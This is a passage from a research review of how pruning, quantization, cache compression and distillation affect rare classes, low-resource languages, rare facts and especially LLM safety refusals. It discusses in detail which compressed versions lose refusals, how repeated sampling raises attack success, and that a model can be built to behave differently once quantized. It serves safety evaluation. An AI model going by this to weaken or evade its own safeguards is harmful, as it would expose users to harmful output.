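Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of rarity more directly in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* by training networks to recognize blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Blond women made up 14 percent of the training photographs and blond men only 0.85 percent. Pruning 95 percent of the weights lowered overall accuracy from 94.7 to 93.4 percent.

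In the same networks, the false positive rate rose by 49.5 percent for men and 6.3 percent for women. Hooker and colleagues conclude that compression sacrifices performance on low-frequency attributes to preserve the overall score. But a false positive here is a man without blond hair whom the network calls blond, and such men are common in the data. The increase was also small in absolute terms, from 0.93 to about 1.39 percent. Errors on blond men, the rare group, are false negatives:

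| Group | Share of training photographs | Missed by original network | Missed after 95% pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men | 0.85% | 62.7% | 67.9% |
| Blond women | 14% | 19.1% | 26.8% |

Whether pruning hurt blond men or blond women more depends on the measure. It raised the error rate by about 5 percentage points for blond men, the rare group, and 8 points for blond women. But the original network recognized only 37 percent of blond men, and pruning eliminated about 14 percent of those correct answers, compared with 10 percent of the correct answers for blond women. Most of the disadvantage for blond men existed before pruning.

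### Rare diseases

Medical images provide stronger evidence that rarity matters. Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, trained two types of network on chest X-rays and on photographs of skin lesions. In the X-ray data, 44,625 training images are labeled "no finding" and only 88 show pneumomediastinum (air in the space between the lungs). The skin data range from 10,944 ordinary moles to 203 dermatofibromas, a kind of benign lump. The researchers removed up to 95 percent of the networks' weights and compared four ways of choosing which to remove, one of them random.

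Under all four methods, rarer classes generally lost a fifth of their score after less pruning than common classes did. They also generally lost more at 95 percent pruning, although some classes were exceptions. Khalid and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a network learns many redundant ways to recognize a common disease and only a few to recognize a rare one.

Their score, average precision, exaggerates the pattern in badly damaged networks. It measures how well a network ranks images that show a disease above images that do not. A network that ranks images at random scores about as high as the label's share of the test set, which is 38 percent for "no finding" and 0.3 percent for the rarest disease in the X-ray test set. When pruning ruins a network, the score for the rare disease therefore falls nearly to zero, while the score for "no finding" falls only to about 38 percent.

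The best evidence comes from a method called SNIP, which keeps the weights with the largest estimated effect on the training loss. Networks pruned this way still worked at high pruning levels, and the rarer classes still tended to lose more. SNIP also preserved rare classes better than removing the smallest weights did. But the researchers fine-tuned the networks after SNIP and not after removing the smallest weights, so the retraining may explain part of the difference.

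### Languages with little training text

A language with little training text is a language model's closest equivalent of a rare class. Marchisio, Dash and colleagues tested four models from the company Cohere, with 8 to 103 billion parameters, in up to 23 languages for *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (2024). In a simple 4-bit version of the largest model, average scores fell by 0.7 percent in languages that use the Latin alphabet and 1.9 percent in the others.

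Cohere did not release the models' training data, so the researchers compared these losses with the amount of text per language in mC4, a public collection of web pages. Across nine languages, the amount of text explained 24 percent of the variation in losses at 8 bits and 63 percent at 4 bits. The effects of alphabet and amount of text are hard to separate, because Arabic, Chinese and Korean all have less text than any of the Latin-alphabet languages tested. Japanese and Italian have almost equal amounts of text and had similar losses, 1.4 and 1.2 percent, which suggests that the amount of text matters more than the alphabet. But Arabic has about a third as much text as either and lost only 1.0 percent.

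One of the models lost much more on harder tasks. A more careful 4-bit version of the 35-billion-parameter model lost 2.2 percent on English math problems and 2.0 percent on general knowledge questions in other languages, but 13.1 percent on math problems in other languages. The equivalent version of the 103-billion-parameter model lost more on math in English (4.4 percent) than in other languages (3.0 percent).

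Automatic tests may also understate the damage. In French and Japanese, the automatic scores of this 103-billion-parameter version fell by only 0.3 and 1.7 percent. But when people compared its answers to 150 demanding prompts with the original model's, they preferred the quantized model only about 42 percent of the time in each language, where 50 percent would mean no difference. The preference for the original appeared even in French, which has far more training text than most languages. With 150 prompts, the standard error is about 4 points, which is too large to rank the languages by how much they lost.

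More recent work covers rarer languages and harsher compression. Marie and Fujita (2025), in *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation*, tested five models on 55 languages. At 4 bits, the two largest models rarely lost more than one point on COMET, an automatic score for translation quality. At 2 bits, the results for translation from English with Qwen3-8B were much less even:

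| Target language | Original | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 85.7 | 83.7 |
| French | 80.8 | 79.2 |
| Polish | 78.6 | 72.5 |
| Bengali | 76.1 | 59.9 |
| Malayalam | 57.9 | 40.6 |
| Zulu | 42.0 | 37.7 |

Bengali lost 16 COMET points, while French lost less than 2. COMET points are not strictly comparable between languages, but a difference this large is hard to dismiss. Marie and Fujita conclude that languages with worse original scores lose more, but the original score cannot be the whole explanation, because Bengali lost far more than Polish even though the two started within three points of each other. Zulu, which Qwen3 does not officially support, started so low that its score could not fall much further.

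Marie and Fujita also tested something close to the averaging argument. If performance in Bengali drops because the calibration text is in English, calibrating on Bengali should help. For Llama-3.1-8B at 2 bits, calibrating on Bengali raised the score for translation into Bengali from 44.9 to 48.0. The original model scored 75.6, so the change recovered only a tenth of the loss. At 4 bits, it made no difference to this score. Most of the damage must therefore come from something other than the language of the calibration text.

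Studies from 2026 confirm that quantization can harm small models much more in other languages than in English. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (Thomas, 2026) tested models with fewer than 4 billion parameters and found that 3-bit quantization increased perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, two to four times as much in other languages as in English. *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (Soualhi, 2026) found that 4-bit versions of small Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models failed to produce valid answers in some languages, and that the languages affected depended on the model family.

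In other results, losses do not grow steadily from common to rare languages. In tests by von Rad and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B quantized with GPTQ kept 99.9 percent of its score on knowledge tests but 90.1 percent of its multilingual score. Yet scores did not consistently fall more in languages with little training text than in other non-English languages. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) reports no disproportionate loss outside English for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, and no significant benefit from calibrating the quantization with text in other languages.

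### Rare facts

Facts can be rare too, and a model has to recall them from its weights. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, pruned models of up to 33 billion parameters. Recall of facts dropped noticeably once they had removed more than 30 percent of the weights, but the models could still use information in the prompt after losing 60 to 70 percent. Smaller models trained from scratch showed the same contrast, so it probably reflects how much a network can store as well as damage from pruning. Quantization harms factual recall less. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Through a Compressed Lens*, found modest losses, which were larger in smaller models, and occasional gains.

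None of this shows that rare facts are lost first, and the two most recent studies disagree. *ACE-Compression* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared a test of school and university subjects with a test of knowledge about particular people and characters, which it treats as rare. Models usually kept more of their score on the academic subjects. The gap was modest under quantization and wider under pruning. But the two tests also differ in ways other than how rare their facts are.

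Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, controlled rarity more carefully and found the opposite. They divided PopQA, a set of about 14,000 factual questions, into three equal groups by how often people view the Wikipedia page of each question's subject. They then tested 105 compressed versions of three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. Nearly all usable versions still answered questions about popular subjects most accurately. But 104 of the 105 kept a larger share of the original model's accuracy on obscure subjects than on popular ones. On a second set of questions, Head-to-Tail, 82 of the 105 did.

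Lucky guesses may explain part of this result. Wu and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained the right words anywhere, and a model can sometimes guess an obscure person's country from the name. Suppose a model guesses 10 percent of the answers correctly in each group and knows another 5 percent of the obscure ones and 35 percent of the popular ones. If compression destroys half of what it knows but doesn't affect its guesses, accuracy falls from 15 to 12.5 percent on obscure subjects and from 45 to 27.5 percent on popular ones. The model has kept 83 percent of its accuracy on obscure subjects and 61 percent on popular ones, although it forgot half of what it knew about each.

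Wu and colleagues also found that many individual answers changed even when average scores stayed stable. Under mild compression, such as 4-bit GPTQ, between 22 and 35 percent of the answers that had been correct on PopQA became wrong, while new correct answers made up for much of the loss. However, a wrong answer does not prove that the model has lost the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), which examines uncompressed models, reports that they store rare facts almost as reliably as popular ones but have more trouble recalling the rare ones. Compression might likewise make a fact harder to recall without erasing it.

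### From rare classes to refusals

Rarity predicts losses best when a group has very few training examples, the model is small, and the compression is severe. At 4 bits or more, the effect of rarity is weak and inconsistent, especially in large models. Difficulty is a more reliable predictor, as compression is most likely to change answers the original model was unsure of. In most of these experiments, the rare group was also the harder one, so they cannot show how compression would affect a behavior that is rare in training but easy for the model.

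Refusing an obviously harmful request may be such a behavior. Olmo 3 was trained on tens of thousands of safety examples, while Khalid's networks were trained on 88 X-rays of their rarest disease. A model can also decline requests about poisons and explosives in nearly the same words, so examples of one may reinforce the other. X-rays of other diseases are less helpful to a network learning to recognize a rare one.

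A classifier that stops recognizing a rare disease only makes more errors, so these experiments cannot show whether a chatbot damaged by compression would comply with harmful requests, refuse everything or write nonsense. The experiments also used a fixed sample of test images, whereas people who attack a chatbot keep looking for requests that work, so even a rare failure may be enough for them to succeed.

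In safety training, the closest match to a rare class is a refusal that few examples cover, such as declining a dangerous request in Bengali. Compression can also weaken the model's Bengali in general. If the results for languages carry over to safety, a small model compressed to 2 or 3 bits could lose its Bengali refusals while still passing every safety test in English.

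## Refusal after quantization

Quantizing a model's weights to 8 bits usually changes its refusals very little, but quantizing to 2 or 3 bits often damages its refusal behavior. The results for 4 bits conflict. Some studies find hardly any change, while one reports that a small model's refusal rate fell by 68 percentage points. Differences in method, model size and how researchers count refusals explain much of the conflict.

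### The first studies

*Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) scored compressed versions of three 13-billion-parameter models in eight areas, including toxicity, privacy and ethics. At 4 bits, Llama 2 13B Chat lost no more than 5 points in any area, and some scores rose. With the GPTQ method, its ethics score went from 54.1 to 76.3. At 3 bits, the GPTQ version lost about 8 points on a test of general knowledge but about 50 on toxicity. Despite standing instructions to avoid toxic content, it responded to 80 percent of the toxicity prompts, compared with 10 to 60 percent for the higher-precision versions.

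Hong and colleagues suspect that this version had lost much of its ability to follow any instruction. When asked to label text "positive" or "negative", it produced fragments such as "neg" or nothing at all. The 3-bit AWQ version followed instructions better and lost at most 5 points on toxicity. Refusal therefore probably failed along with instruction-following rather than before it, and scores on the knowledge test barely reflected either loss.

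*Beyond Perplexity* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) also reported that quantization did less harm than pruning, but it measured toxicity, bias and truthfulness instead of refusal.

A year later, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, compared four quantization methods on 1,067 difficult safety questions. An AI judge, which agreed with human raters 92 percent of the time, labeled these shares of the answers safe:

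| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| 4-bit AWQ | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| 4-bit QUIK | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| 4-bit QUIP# | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| 2-bit AQLM | 89.0% | 77.9% |
| 2-bit QUIP# | 84.3% | 70.1% |

QUIK, which leaves the most sensitive weights unquantized, was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral, so developers can't assume that a method that worked on one model will work on another. Using more bits also didn't always make a model safer. Llama was safer at 2 bits with AQLM than at 4 bits with QUIP#.

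Five linguists also rated the answers of four Llama versions. They judged 7.4 percent of the original's answers unsafe, compared with 7.8 percent for the 4-bit QUIK version and 13.5 percent for the 2-bit QUIP# version. The 2-bit version also produced gibberish or repetition in 6.3 percent of its answers, compared with 0.7 percent for the original. The fourth version, edited to remove its refusals, gave unsafe answers 37 percent of the time. Yet it scored exactly the same as the original on SafetyBench, the multiple-choice test that Wee and colleagues used, so a model can lose its refusals without any change in its SafetyBench score.

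### Stable text quality, fewer refusals

The largest reported losses at 4 bits come from Kadadekar's *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026). The paper examines how often engineers would miss an unsafe model if they took the common shortcut of testing a quantized model's safety only when its writing has got worse.

The study covers six reference versions and 45 compressed versions of Llama 3.2 (1 and 3 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (1.5 and 7 billion), Phi-2 and Mistral-7B. Of the compressed versions, 34 are GGUF files at 2 to 8 bits, five are 4-bit AWQ models and six are 4-bit GPTQ models. Each of the 51 versions answered 735 prompts that tested quality and 468 that tested safety. One quality measure was BERTScore, which estimates how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer.

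Kadadekar calls a version a "hidden danger" if its quality fell by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10. Nine versions met this definition, and a tenth narrowly missed it because its quality fell by 2.12 points:

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
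| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral-7B (near miss) | Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |

Seven of the nine are among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions. Two more of those 11, both made from Qwen2.5 1.5B, lost quality and safety together, so a quality check would have caught them. The remaining two are the versions of Qwen2.5 7B.

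The GGUF versions did much better. In their names, the digit after "Q" is roughly the number of bits per weight. The last column below uses an AI judge's count of refusals:

| Format | Versions | Hidden dangers | Largest change in judged refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
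| AWQ (4-bit) | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ (4-bit) | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

Kadadekar recommends Q5_K_M as the lowest precision to consider, but still advises reviewing its safety. One of the six Q4_K_M versions failed the study's combined safety checks, although judged refusal changed no more in Q4_K_M than in Q5_K_M.

Kadadekar also correlated each measure of quality with each measure of safety, separately for every model. All 36 pairs of measures had a positive correlation in some models and a negative one in others. This shows that nobody should use these quality scores to predict safety. It is not evidence that the models differ in some deeper way, because six models would split on a given pair 97 percent of the time if the signs were random. The individual versions in the first table are better evidence.

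### A screen based on the wording of refusals

Models tend to refuse in stock phrases. In the versions that lost many refusals, the remaining ones had more varied openings and were longer. Kadadekar built a screening index, the Refusal Template Stability Index, from four features:

- the share of refusals that begin with the most common opening
- the number of different openings relative to the number of refusals
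- how evenly the refusals are spread over those openings
- the average length of a refusal

For each feature, Kadadekar measured how much each version differed from its reference model and rescaled the differences to run from 0 to 1 across the study. The index is the sum of the four rescaled differences, with more weight on features that correlated more strongly with lost refusals. In the GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, for example, the share of refusals with the most common opening fell by 34 percentage points and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens. Its index was 0.43, above the cutoff of 0.10.

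Of the 45 compressed versions, 23 fell below the cutoff, and none of those was among the ten dangerous versions in the first table. But Kadadekar chose the features, weights and cutoff using the same 45 versions. Recalculating the weights with one version left out at a time gave the same result, though this does not test the choice of features or cutoff. With only ten dangerous versions, the true detection rate could be as low as 72 percent. Counting different openings caught nine of the ten by itself.

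The index would not save much work either. To calculate it, an engineer has to collect both versions' answers to harmful requests, and could count the refusals in those answers instead.

Kadadekar also tried four methods of finding the dangerous versions by examining the models' internals, but these were less successful. They were tested on 17 versions, comprising the six originals and the AWQ and GPTQ models.

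- Uncertainty about the first token of the answer changed about as much in harmless versions as in dangerous ones.
- The "refusal direction", a pattern of activations that separates harmful from harmless requests, stayed almost the same in every version, with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to the original.
- Changes in how confident the models were did not separate the two groups.
- Neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless requests took on 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but they did so in safe and dangerous versions alike.

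These tests covered 17 versions, so they could have detected only large differences. Still, a model can evidently stop acting on its internal signal for harmful requests even when that signal is almost unchanged.

### How reliable the large losses are

The largest falls in refusal rate, of 50 or 60 points, are far too big to be due to chance. The changes are all multiples of 1/220, so each rate probably rests on 220 answers. If a model refuses about 70 percent of requests, the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 4 points. A fall of 12 points is about three standard errors, which is weaker evidence when a study makes 45 comparisons.

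How refusal was measured is a bigger problem. The drops in the first table come from a direct count, apparently by a program that searches for refusal phrases, not from the AI judge. For the Q4_K_M version of Mistral-7B, phrase-matching and the judge differed by 65 points. By the judge's count, no GPTQ version changed by more than 51 points, so the 68-point drop is at least partly due to how refusal was measured. Chimeraforge's *Conclusive Report 134-137*, which covers related tests on Llama 3.2 models, found that automated safety classifiers agreed with AI judges barely more often than chance on one common set of harmful requests.

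Kadadekar had a second AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 answers. Its labels matched the first judge's on 90 percent of them, and all ten versions stayed in the same category, but no human checked the labels.

The software also differed between formats. Kadadekar ran the GGUF files in Ollama, a program built on llama.cpp, and the AWQ and GPTQ models in two other programs. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026), which describes the same 51 combinations, attributes the AWQ and GPTQ quality scores to separate runs. Programs can differ in how they put a request into the chat format a model expects, and the wrong format can weaken refusals even without quantization.

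A difference of this kind might explain why BERTScore rose by more than 8 points in two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. Rounding a model's weights adds errors, so it should not make the model's writing much better. The answers may have become shorter or changed format, which could have raised the quality score while hiding a real loss of quality. The versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral-7B do not have this problem, as their quality scores hardly changed, but they lost far fewer refusals.

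Most of these objections don't change the practical conclusion. Even if a software fault caused the missing refusals, the quality check failed to catch it, and users would still get a model that refuses less. But the study is weak evidence that AWQ and GPTQ themselves reduce refusals this much.

### Quantization compared with sampling temperature

*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) found much less damage from 4-bit AWQ. Prasad and Pal tested nine models at 16, 8 and 4 bits and at six temperatures from 0 to 1. Temperature controls how often a model picks a token other than its top-scoring one. Six AI models judged about 322,000 answers.

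In seven of the nine models, the attack success rate at 4 bits was no higher than in the original model. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safety before quantization. Its rate rose from 18.5 to 36 percent. Prasad and Pal conclude that ordinary 4-bit and 8-bit quantization can be reasonable for strongly aligned models.

They consider temperature the larger risk, although it changed the average attack success rate only modestly. At higher temperatures, vulnerable models more often refused a request on one attempt and complied on another. Measured instability reached 53 percent at temperature 1. This helps an attacker who can repeat a request. If a model complies with a request one time in ten, it has a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of complying at least once in ten independent attempts. Testing each request once and averaging the results would give a compliance rate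 of 10 percent.

High temperature and quantization together usually did less harm than the sum of their separate effects, so combining them does not seem to make either one more harmful.

Other studies also found that temperature makes refusals less stable, but their results differ on its average effect. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B changed its decision on 5.1 percent of requests at temperature 0 and 23.6 percent at temperature 1. Yet models complied with harmful requests least often at temperature 1, perhaps because their answers became less coherent. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports more harmful answers at temperature 0.7 than at 0 for models based on Llama, but no clear difference for those based on Mistral. *Q-resafe* (2025) gives an example in which lowering the temperature from 0.9 to 0.7 made Llama 2 7B comply.

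*Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024), a study of harmful requests with random changes to their text, ranks the two risks in the opposite order. Storing the weights in 4 bits tended to reduce safety, by 10.5 percent for Llama 3, while sampling rarely reduced it and more often improved it. But when the requests had no random changes, a higher temperature made attacks more successful. The ranking therefore depends on the attack and on whether researchers count the average answer or the worst of several.

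### Small models for phones and other devices

People often quantize models to run them on a phone, a laptop or a machine in a factory. In *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested six models suited to such devices. They sent each model 100 harmful requests at 16, 8 and 4 bits, at temperature 0. At 4 bits, each model complied with between 2 and 10 of the requests that its original had refused. At 8 bits, each complied with between 1 and 8. Li and colleagues conclude that compression "systematically degrades guardrails".

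Their own figures do not support this for quantization. They also report how many decisions changed in either direction, so subtracting the lost refusals gives the number of requests that only the quantized model refused. At 4 bits, the results were:

| Model | Refusals lost | Refusals gained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5 | 16 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4 | 1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4 | 4 |
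| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 4 |
| Mistral-7B | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 34 | 46 |

Across the six models, the 4-bit versions refused slightly more often overall than the originals. Quantization also changed which requests the models refused, most of all in Phi-3.5-mini, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral-7B. The 4-bit versions answered some requests that the originals refused, which gives attackers new openings.

Some of these changes may be background variation. Llama 3.1 8B changed its decision on 6 percent of requests, close to the 5.1 percent that *The Instability of Safety* reports for the same model at temperature 0 without quantization. The two studies used different requests and counting methods, so the comparison is rough, but it shows why researchers should also run the original model twice.

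The detector Li and colleagues used is also crude. It counts an answer as a refusal if the first 64 tokens contain any of nine expressions, including "sorry", "illegal" and "dangerous". An answer that warns the user that something is illegal and then explains how to do it would therefore count as a refusal. The article's example of a failure is a phishing email written by a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5 1.5B, which is not one of the six models in the results.

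### Why the results disagree

Two studies tested Llama 3.2 1B at 4 bits. Kadadekar reports that its refusal rate fell by more than 60 points with AWQ and GPTQ, while judged refusal changed by less than 3 points in GGUF's Q4_K_M format. Li and colleagues used another 4-bit format, NF4, and found a net gain of 11 refusals in 100 requests. The model size and number of bits are the same in all three cases, so something else must cause most of the difference. It could be the quantization method, the software or the way refusals were counted.

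AWQ and GPTQ calibrate the model on sample text, while NF4 needs none. This fits the averaging argument, since calibrating on ordinary text does nothing specific to preserve refusals. Hong and colleagues repeated their quantization with three random calibration samples and found that, with GPTQ, some scores varied by more than 5 points at 4 bits and by even more at 3 bits. But Prasad and Pal also used AWQ at 4 bits and found little harm in most models. Calibration may therefore add to the damage in some models, but it can't be enough to cause the damage by itself.

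*Model size.* In Kadadekar's study, the AWQ and GPTQ versions of Llama 3.2 1B lost 62 and 68 points, while those of Llama 3.2 3B lost 23 and 21. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B changed its decisions less often than Llama 3.2 1B. But Gemma 2 2B changed its decisions less often than the larger Mistral-7B, so size is only part of the explanation.

*The original safety training.* SmolLM3-3B was the least safe of Prasad and Pal's models before quantization and got clearly worse. Kharinaev and colleagues found a similar pattern at 2 bits, where Mistral started out less safe than Llama and lost more safety. The analysis by Tran and colleagues would suggest this pattern, since borderline decisions are the easiest to change. The pattern does not hold at 4 bits, because two of the three methods reduced Llama's safety more than AWQ reduced Mistral's.

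Kadadekar counts refusals, as do Li and colleagues, while Prasad and Pal report attack success rates. A damaged model that stopped refusing but wrote nothing useful would look much worse by refusal count than by attack success rate.

The number format can affect refusals even when the number of bits stays the same. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) left the weights at 16 bits, quantized only the cache of intermediate results, and counted how many of the original model's refusals turned into compliance. With evenly spaced 8-bit values, Qwen2.5 7B lost 0.2 percent of its refusals. It lost 30.3 percent with an 8-bit floating-point format that many servers offer, which uses five bits for the range of the numbers and two for their fractional part. A similar format with four bits for the range and three for the fraction lost 7.1 percent.

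Quantizing the cache to 4 bits eliminated 0.8 percent of refusals in Llama 3.1 8B, 15.2 percent in Mistral-7B and 90.3 percent in Qwen2.5 7B. Mistral's ability to predict text barely changed, so a routine quality check would have missed the problem. Qwen's damage was easier to detect. Its perplexity had already risen about 1,800-fold at 6 bits, and its instruction-following score had fallen from 69.5 to 16.8 percent. Qwen may therefore have answered many of the requests it no longer refused with nonsense rather than harmful advice.

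Severe quantization can also leave a model mostly unable to tell unsafe requests from harmless ones. With a 2-bit cache, Yi-1.5-9B complied with 55 percent of the unsafe requests it had previously refused, and it refused 85 percent of harmless requests, up from 2 percent.

### Large models and models trained at low precision

Most of this evidence comes from models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, which are far smaller than the leading systems. Kadadekar warns against applying the results to models of 13 billion parameters or more. The cache experiments included models with up to 72 billion. Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, kept its refusals with a 4-bit cache, while its 7-billion-parameter relative did not. But Qwen2.5 72B lost 98 percent of its refusals with a 2-bit cache, so a large model can still lose its refusals if its cache is compressed enough. Quantizing the cache introduces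 different errors from quantizing the weights, so the cache results can't replace direct tests of large models with quantized weights.

Outsiders cannot run such tests on closed models, because they can query only the version a company serves and often don't know its precision. The company would have to compare that version with the one it tested before release and publish the results.

Models are usually quantized after safety training, but the developers of some newer open models account for quantization during post-training. OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, which store most of their weights in about 4 bits, were trained this way. They could therefore adjust to the rounding while still learning how to respond to harmful requests, so the argument that rounding erases small changes from safety training is weaker for these models. The 4-bit version is also the reference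 model, so safety tests on the released weights apply to what people download.

Measuring how much low precision degrades such a model is harder. Converting it to 16 bits does not recover a more precise original, because the values stay rounded. A fair comparison would need a second model with the same training at full precision, which probably only the developer can afford. None of the experiments described above includes such a pair. The usual concerns also apply if somebody compresses the released model further, for example to fit it on a smaller machine, or serves it with a quantized cache.

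Someone can deliberately design a model to behave differently after quantization, so whoever releases a quantized model has to test the exact version that people will use.

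## Refusal after pruning and distillation

Removing whole layers from a small model can cut its refusal rate roughly in half, but it damages mathematics and tool use even more. A short round of retraining can restore refusal if the data include refusals. During distillation, a student model that already refuses harmful requests can become less safe while learning from harmless text.

### Small models with layers removed

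Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed layers from four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. They chose the layers that changed their input least, assuming that these contribute least to the model's output. Llama 3.2 1B and OLMo 2 1B each lost 2 of 16 layers, SmolLM2 1.7B lost 4 of 24, and Qwen2.5 1.5B lost 7 of 28.

The original models refused 66 to 97 percent of 100 unsafe prompts from XSTest, while the pruned models refused 29 to 51 percent. The pruned models also kept at most 7 percent of their score in school mathematics and at most 5 percent in function calling (writing a correctly formatted command for another program).

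The study's main safety measure is a balanced score, the average of the share of unsafe prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts answered. The pruned models kept 75 to 85 percent of this score, but the figure is misleading. A model that refuses every prompt scores 50, and so does one that refuses none. Llama's score fell from 83 to about 62, so it lost most of its 33-point lead over a model that cannot tell the two kinds of prompt apart. The safety column below counts only the part of the score above 50:

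| Model | Safety kept | Instruction-following kept | Mathematics kept | Function calling kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 39% | 43% | 7% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 29% | 33% | 6% | 5% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 64% | 66% | 2% | 4% |

In three of the four models, safety and instruction-following declined by nearly the same proportion, and in Qwen safety declined less. This is consistent with rarity having no effect on which behaviors compression removes first. However, the experiment is not a strong test of the averaging argument, because 21 of the 126 examples used to choose layers came from safety data, which ordinary calibration text lacks.

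When the pruned models stopped refusing unsafe prompts, some of their answers were probably not harmful. The models often wrote broken text, and Dhoka and colleagues did not judge whether the answers to unsafe prompts were harmful. When prompts asked pruned Llama for JSON, a common data format, only 10 percent of its answers could be parsed as JSON.

### A planner that left out the safety data

The researchers then healed the pruned models by training them on six sets of examples, one of which mixed harmful requests with ordinary instructions. Each pruned model learned to imitate answers written by its unpruned original. When the researchers split the healing budget of one million tokens equally among the sets, about 167,000 tokens went to safety, and the balanced safety score recovered to 96 to 104 percent of its original value in all four models. Mathematics scores recovered to only 15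 to 38 percent.

They also tested a program that plans the split. It runs 21 short trial healings, fits a curve that predicts how each ability will improve with more tokens, and chooses the split with the highest total predicted score. For Qwen, the program gave the safety data no tokens. The following table compares the results. The two approximate refusal rates are calculated from the balanced scores.

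| Version of Qwen2.5 1.5B | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97% | 51% | 73 |
| Healed, equal split | about 99% | 59% | 70 |
| Healed, split by amount of damage | about 68% | 9% | 80 |
| Healed, planner's split | 50% | 6% | 72 |

In the planner's version, the refusal rate was 47 percentage points lower on unsafe prompts and 45 points lower on harmless ones. The balanced score averages the loss on unsafe prompts with the gain on harmless ones, so it fell by only one point. By this measure, which the planner used, safety had recovered almost completely.

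The planner probably left out the safety data because the original Qwen refuses so many harmless prompts. A model that imitates Qwen's safety answers regains refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, so its balanced score improves little. The planner was maximizing this score, which can be the same for a cautious model and a permissive one. It had no instruction to make the model more compliant.

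Some companies might prefer the new version, since the original refused half of the harmless prompts. But they could make that choice only if they saw both refusal rates. SmolLM2 changed similarly. It refused 75 percent of unsafe prompts and 21 percent of harmless ones with an equal split, but 43 percent and 8 percent with a variant of the planner.

A measurement error also affected the planning. The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if its first 300 characters contained one of 27 phrases. At first, their program missed refusals written with a curly apostrophe, which Llama 3.2 uses in words like "can’t". They fixed the error and rescored every answer, but the planner had already divided Llama's budget using the wrong scores. The corrected program's labels matched a human's on 92 percent of 240 answers.

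### Light pruning and deliberate pruning

Pruning does not always weaken refusals. *Compressed but Compromised?*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, reports that pruning 10 to 30 percent of a model made it more resistant to jailbreaks, as did quantization down to 4 bits, but that heavier compression made models more vulnerable. Dhoka's models lost 12.5 to 25 percent of their layers and refused far less, so the effect of pruning depends heavily on what is removed as well as how much.

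The two results also concern different requests. Many jailbreaks work only if the model can follow a complicated role-play or decode a disguised instruction. A slightly damaged model may be worse at these tasks but still recognize an openly harmful request. If so, some of the added resistance comes from a loss of ability.

Other researchers prune models specifically to make them safer. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, looked for weights that contribute more to a model's unsafe answers than to its safe ones. Their method has four steps:

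1. Collect unsafe and safe answers from the model itself, and keep 32 varied examples of each.
2. Score each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of the activations it acts on, counting only the tokens of the answer.
3. Divide each weight's score on unsafe answers by its score on safe answers.
4. Remove a tenth of the weights in one part of the network, recalculate the scores and repeat until about 3 percent of all weights are gone.

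The most thorough version compares several sequences of removals and keeps the best. It produced these changes in three models from the company Mistral:

| Model | Unsafe answers | Harmless prompts refused | Answer quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
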